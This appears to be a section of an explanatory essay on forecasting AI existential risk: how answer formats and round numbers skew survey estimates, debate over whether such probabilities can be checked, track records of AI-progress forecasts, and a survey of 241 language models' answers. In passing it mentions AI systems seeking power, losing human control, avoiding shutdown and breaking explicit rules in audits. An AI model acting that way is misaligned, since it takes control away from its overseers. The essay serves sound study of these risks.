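Logically equivalent answer formats can produce different estimates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions produced different answers on every forecasting question in the 2016 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect of answer format when it surveyed several hundred members of the public alongside the XPT.

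Karger describes the experiment in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When asked for percentages, the public gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The researchers then asked again for answers in the form "1 in X", giving eight or ten examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, which is 600,000 times smaller than the earlier 2%.

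The format and the examples probably both mattered, but the experiment can't show which mattered more because the researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%". Someone who wants to express "very unlikely" might therefore choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. When the institute removed the lowest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest remaining number. They may have had no particular number in mind and only meant that the risk was tiny.

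Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said on a podcast that she was an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

By September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. In a comment under its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee writing in a personal capacity expected a smaller effect in these groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another reader replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If the experts' 3% fell by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' 0.38% fell by a factor of 1,000, both estimates would be three or four in a million.

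Grace thinks it unlikely that ESPAI respondents who answer "5%" mean something far smaller. Someone who believed 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny number. And if a few comparisons with the odds of a lightning strike were enough to change people's minds, those who had thought most about advanced AI should give lower figures, but theirs are similar or somewhat higher. Grace adds that even if the effect is real, the lower answers may not be more reliable.

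The first argument is weaker than it looks, because the public also gave a median of 5% for extinction from any cause before switching to 1 in 15 million. The third is better, although people who think a lot about AI may have been more worried from the start. The evidence for superforecasters is more direct. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so the percentage format didn't stop them from giving tiny probabilities. The format therefore seems unlikely to have affected their answers as much as the public's, but a tenfold effect is quite possible and would matter a great deal.

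A simple test would be to give some people the examples as percentages and others the same examples as odds. One reader of the institute's announcement also suggested including more common events, such as rolling a five with a fair die.

Published figures are easier to compare when they have the same denominator. The difference between the XPT's 3% and 0.38%, for example, is clearer as 300 and 38 in 10,000 than as 1 in 33 and 1 in 263.

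### Round numbers

All the ESPAI medians in the table are exactly 5% or 10%, because respondents mostly choose round numbers. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more is often a better basis for comparison. For example, the median for the question about control was twice as high as for the general question, but this share was only slightly higher.

Rounding can also make a median look more certain than it is. When many people round to the same answer, the confidence interval around the median tends to be narrow, as a reader of the institute's announcement pointed out. A narrow interval means that a similar sample would probably produce a similar median, but each person could still be very unsure of their answer.

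Rough numbers are still better than words. The Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* cites a four-year experiment in geopolitical forecasting as evidence that asking experts for a number adds useful information. For example, a listener who heard only Khan's optimism might have guessed a figure much lower than the 15% Khan gave.

### Ratios and differences

Comparable figures can be compared by their ratio or by their level, and Karger recommends choosing according to the purpose. The ratio matters when calculating expected harm, because a 3% risk justifies ten times as much spending as a 0.3% risk, while a 60% risk justifies only slightly more than a 50% risk. The level matters more to a government that wants to keep the risk below 5%. Experts who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 12% and superforecasters who put it at 2% would disagree about whether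 the government had already met that goal.

How much closer the XPT's two groups seem to have moved depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. At the start, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap more than halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve.

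## Whether the numbers can be checked

Comparing surveys shows how far people disagree, but not who is right. With most forecasts, we can find out by waiting to see what happens. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a certain probability happen about that often. For example, if a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 200 days, it should rain on about 20 of them.

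Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts. Survival would also provide little evidence about which forecast was right. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and a bystander thinks each is equally likely to be right. If humanity survives, the odds in favour of the lower figure rise by a factor of 0.999/0.9, or 1.11, so after more than 70 years the bystander's confidence in it has risen from 50% to 53%.

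Forecasting skill is real where people can measure it. Tournaments usually measure it with the Brier score, a squared-error penalty. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that pooled forecasts scored 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for ordinary forecasters, but warns that tournament questions are much tidier than real situations. The dispute is whether that skill carries over to forecasts of AI catastrophe.

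### No reference class, no tested model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such estimates are unreliable, or at least that nobody can show they are reliable. Their July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, starts from the idea that a government needs reasons it can explain to the people whose freedom it restricts. A probability is not a reason in itself, so they look for something that could support it.

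Past cases can sometimes support a probability estimate. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. For AI catastrophe, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't use any of these to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that every event is unique to some degree, but they consider AI catastrophe far more so than the geopolitical events that superforecasters became known for predicting.

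A tested theory could also support a probability estimate. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, though none ever has, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are. Data from nuclear tests helps them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, but that assumption has no bearing on whether people would keep control of it. Carlsmith's six premises are laid out like a model, but the probability he gives each one is his own judgement.

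The remaining way to check an estimate is to look at the forecaster's track record. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe them, because predicting elections is too different from predicting aliens.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a track record shows very little about how well someone forecasts rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so it greatly overstates the probability of the rarest events. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F had the better Brier score.

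That number is so large because F and G forecast different events, so luck can outweigh the small difference in their skill. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, or about 800 if every event had a true chance below 1%. People can therefore detect exaggerated estimates of rare events. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and those estimates are right, about three of the events should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. But the 300 events would have to be things like dam failures and bank collapses, and a good record on those might not carry over to AI. The objection about reference classes is therefore much stronger than the one about rare events.

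The essay also lists reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. A biased election forecaster would discover the bias after a few elections, but people forecasting existential risk get no such correction. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside most reasons why estimates might be too low. They argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI development.

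They republished the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation made P(doom) front-page news. In a new preface, they wrote that the latest estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024 and did not come from "a validated model or method". They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and they don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable.

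### Guessing is hard to avoid

Katja Grace answers this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' FAQ about ESPAI. She argues that a government deciding whether to hurry or regulate a technology is already relying on a guess about its benefits and harms. Where no trustworthy model exists, she would rather have the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

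ESPAI shows that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, and it would still show this if every respondent's number were wrong by a factor of ten. Grace also points out that people have often claimed nobody in the field has this worry, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that such figures mostly measure how much different groups worry about AI, but that is what the figures need to measure to test this claim. Grace doesn't claim much more for them, and calls them rough estimates that should prompt closer study.

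A reader of the 2024 essay objected that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. This is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe what they regard as the median outcome and say they have not tried to quantify probabilities. Leaving out the number doesn't make the forecast better founded. Their point about the burden of proof may justify treating the two sides differently in politics, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

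Another reply, from a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, is that probabilities make people accountable, because others can see who keeps getting AI progress right. This works only for questions that will be answered soon. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that some people who expect superintelligence to arrive soon have impressive forecasting records. Such a record is a good reason to listen to them about the speed of AI progress, but a weaker reason to trust their estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

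A second reader of the essay raised a problem that better data wouldn't solve. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI risk has no such baseline, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making a usable product, so it is often unclear how much preventive effort an estimate assumes. The estimate may also change that effort. If a warning of a 20% risk frightens governments into acting, it may have been right even if no disaster follows.

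Well-founded numbers don't guarantee that governments will act. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 report, written before Covid-19, that put the cost of adequate pandemic preparation at $1–2 per person per year in most countries. Governments spent far too little, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they still do.

### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

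Both sides accept forecasts of AI milestones, which people can check within a few years. But the easiest milestones to check are often not the important ones. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it had little relevance to policy.

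The 2023 ESPAI asked researchers about the feasibility of 39 tasks, counting a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year. Grace and colleagues report that the researchers gave all but six of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The researchers expected AI to be able to fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028. By the end of 2025, AI had passed the human baseline on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that includes fine-tuning GPT-2, although that score covered only five of the seven problems.

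Solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics, was among the tasks with the latest dates. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's model Claude to find a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, and released it in November 2026. The mathematician guided the approach, so a strict judge might say AI has not yet done this alone.

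About half of all milestones should arrive before their 50% dates, so early arrivals don't prove that the researchers were badly calibrated. A fair test would score all 39 tasks, not just the ones that made headlines. The task forecasts also fit poorly with the forecast for HLMI. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved one year earlier on average, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, so respondents can't have been working out the HLMI date from the tasks. They also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, so if it doesn't arrive by then, that will be no evidence against them.

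The XPT provides a better test because its participants spent months on their answers. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that participants had given to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
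| best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| best score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. An earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, from 2021 to 2023, had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The experts' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating. Narayanan and Kapoor remark in passing that anyone who does use the XPT's risk figures should prefer the superforecasters', because forecasting specialists usually beat domain experts. These results weaken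 that argument, since the superforecasters did worse than the experts at predicting AI progress.

The result of each of the four questions favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a ratio of between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that figure would be right only if the questions were independent. One surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, probably explains all four results, so the correct combined ratio may not be much higher than the ratio for a single question.

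The participants expected green hydrogen to cost much less than it does, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they do, so they were not too cautious about technology in general. The superforecasters came closer than the experts on both questions. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend.

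People who follow AI closely have done better over shorter periods. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for the end of the year from 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and followers on social media. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
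| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

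The forecasters were very accurate about two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. They did worse on events outside the laboratory, underestimating revenue by almost half and expecting three times as much public concern as there was. OpenAI raised its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which they had given only a 30% chance. A catastrophe would also happen outside the laboratory, so their success with benchmarks gives limited reassurance about forecasts of one.

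### Whether accurate forecasters worry more

Researchers have been interested for years in whether near-term accuracy can be used to judge long-term forecasts. In a Delphi study for the research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), participants rated how to validate forecasts as both the most important question and the most feasible to study.

So far, near-term accuracy in the XPT hasn't helped to check the participants' estimates of existential risk. Those who did best on the 38 questions gave much the same estimates as those who did worst, with correlations close to zero. However, many of the questions concerned climate, weapons or disease, so the result is weak evidence about people who are good at forecasting AI in particular.

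On the AI questions alone, the experts were more accurate, and they also gave higher estimates of extinction risk. Similarly, the AI Digest's forecasters predicted benchmarks well, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome. But these comparisons are between whole groups that differ in many other ways. The AI Digest's group forecast only one year ahead, and it answered when rapid progress was already obvious. Within that group, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

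Another measure from the XPT, how accurately participants predicted one another's answers, favours low estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure put the risk of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Understanding opponents' arguments may make people less worried. But people also tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with an unusually high estimate would probably predict the others' answers badly, whether or not the estimate was right.

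### Errors about capabilities and errors about goals

Nearly all these tests concern what AI can do. That matters mainly for event A, the arrival of capable planning systems, and much less for B, whether such systems have goals that give them reason to seek power. Even the AI Digest's question about "model autonomy" was about whether a model could avoid being shut down, not whether it would try.

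When forecasters have underestimated AI, how much they should change an estimate depends on the reason for it. Two of Carlsmith's reviewers, Wallace and the software engineer, put the total at 2%. Faster progress would raise Wallace's figure sharply but leave the engineer's almost unchanged, because only Wallace's was based on doubt that anyone would build the systems.

The two kinds of error could still share a cause. The sceptics whom Rosenberg and colleagues studied started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Expecting slow change helped forecasters on hydrogen and carbon capture but misled them on AI benchmarks. The record of past forecasts can't show whether an AI catastrophe is more like the slow-changing cases or the benchmarks, which is the reference-class problem again.

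Forecasts about AI's behaviour would test B more directly, but few exist, and ESPAI's question about power-seeking by 2043 is too vague to be much of a test. Organisers could ask more precise questions, such as how often next year's models will break an explicit rule in an audit their developers haven't seen. Comparing a few years of these forecasts with the results would show who understands how training shapes goals, at least in systems like today's.

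### What 241 language models answered

On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers ESPAI's general question about extinction or disempowerment, word for word (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered, and Kauk averaged the five answers.

| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
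|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models | 10% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

The models also selected the most likely main cause from four options, and chose loss of control over AI in 88% of their answers. Each answer could include only one cause, so the 88% isn't the share of the risk they attributed to loss of control.

Agreement among the 241 models is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be, because the models learned from much of the same text. That text probably included ESPAI's results and the well-known estimates of people such as Hinton. References to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like appear in 18% of the models' explanations, and such sources may have influenced other answers without being mentioned. Developers also train models in how to answer sensitive questions, often in similar ways.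 Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and may give users the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

Shared errors make a large sample much less informative. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* forecasters is as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of 241 models is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but it could easily be that high among models that draw on the same polls.

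Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as repetition. The typical estimate rose from 7% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. When models reasoned for longer, their best guesses hardly changed, but the upper ends of their 90% intervals rose. Stronger models might be better at assessing the danger, or they might just reproduce more of what worried experts have written. Newer models' estimates were also closer to one another than older models' were, which fits either explanation.

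Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether their answers stay the same. If such a model still answered about 10%, it could not simply be copying the polls. That would not show that 10% is accurate, because the model would still have learned from people's arguments about AI, and it would have no more evidence from an actual AI catastrophe than they do.
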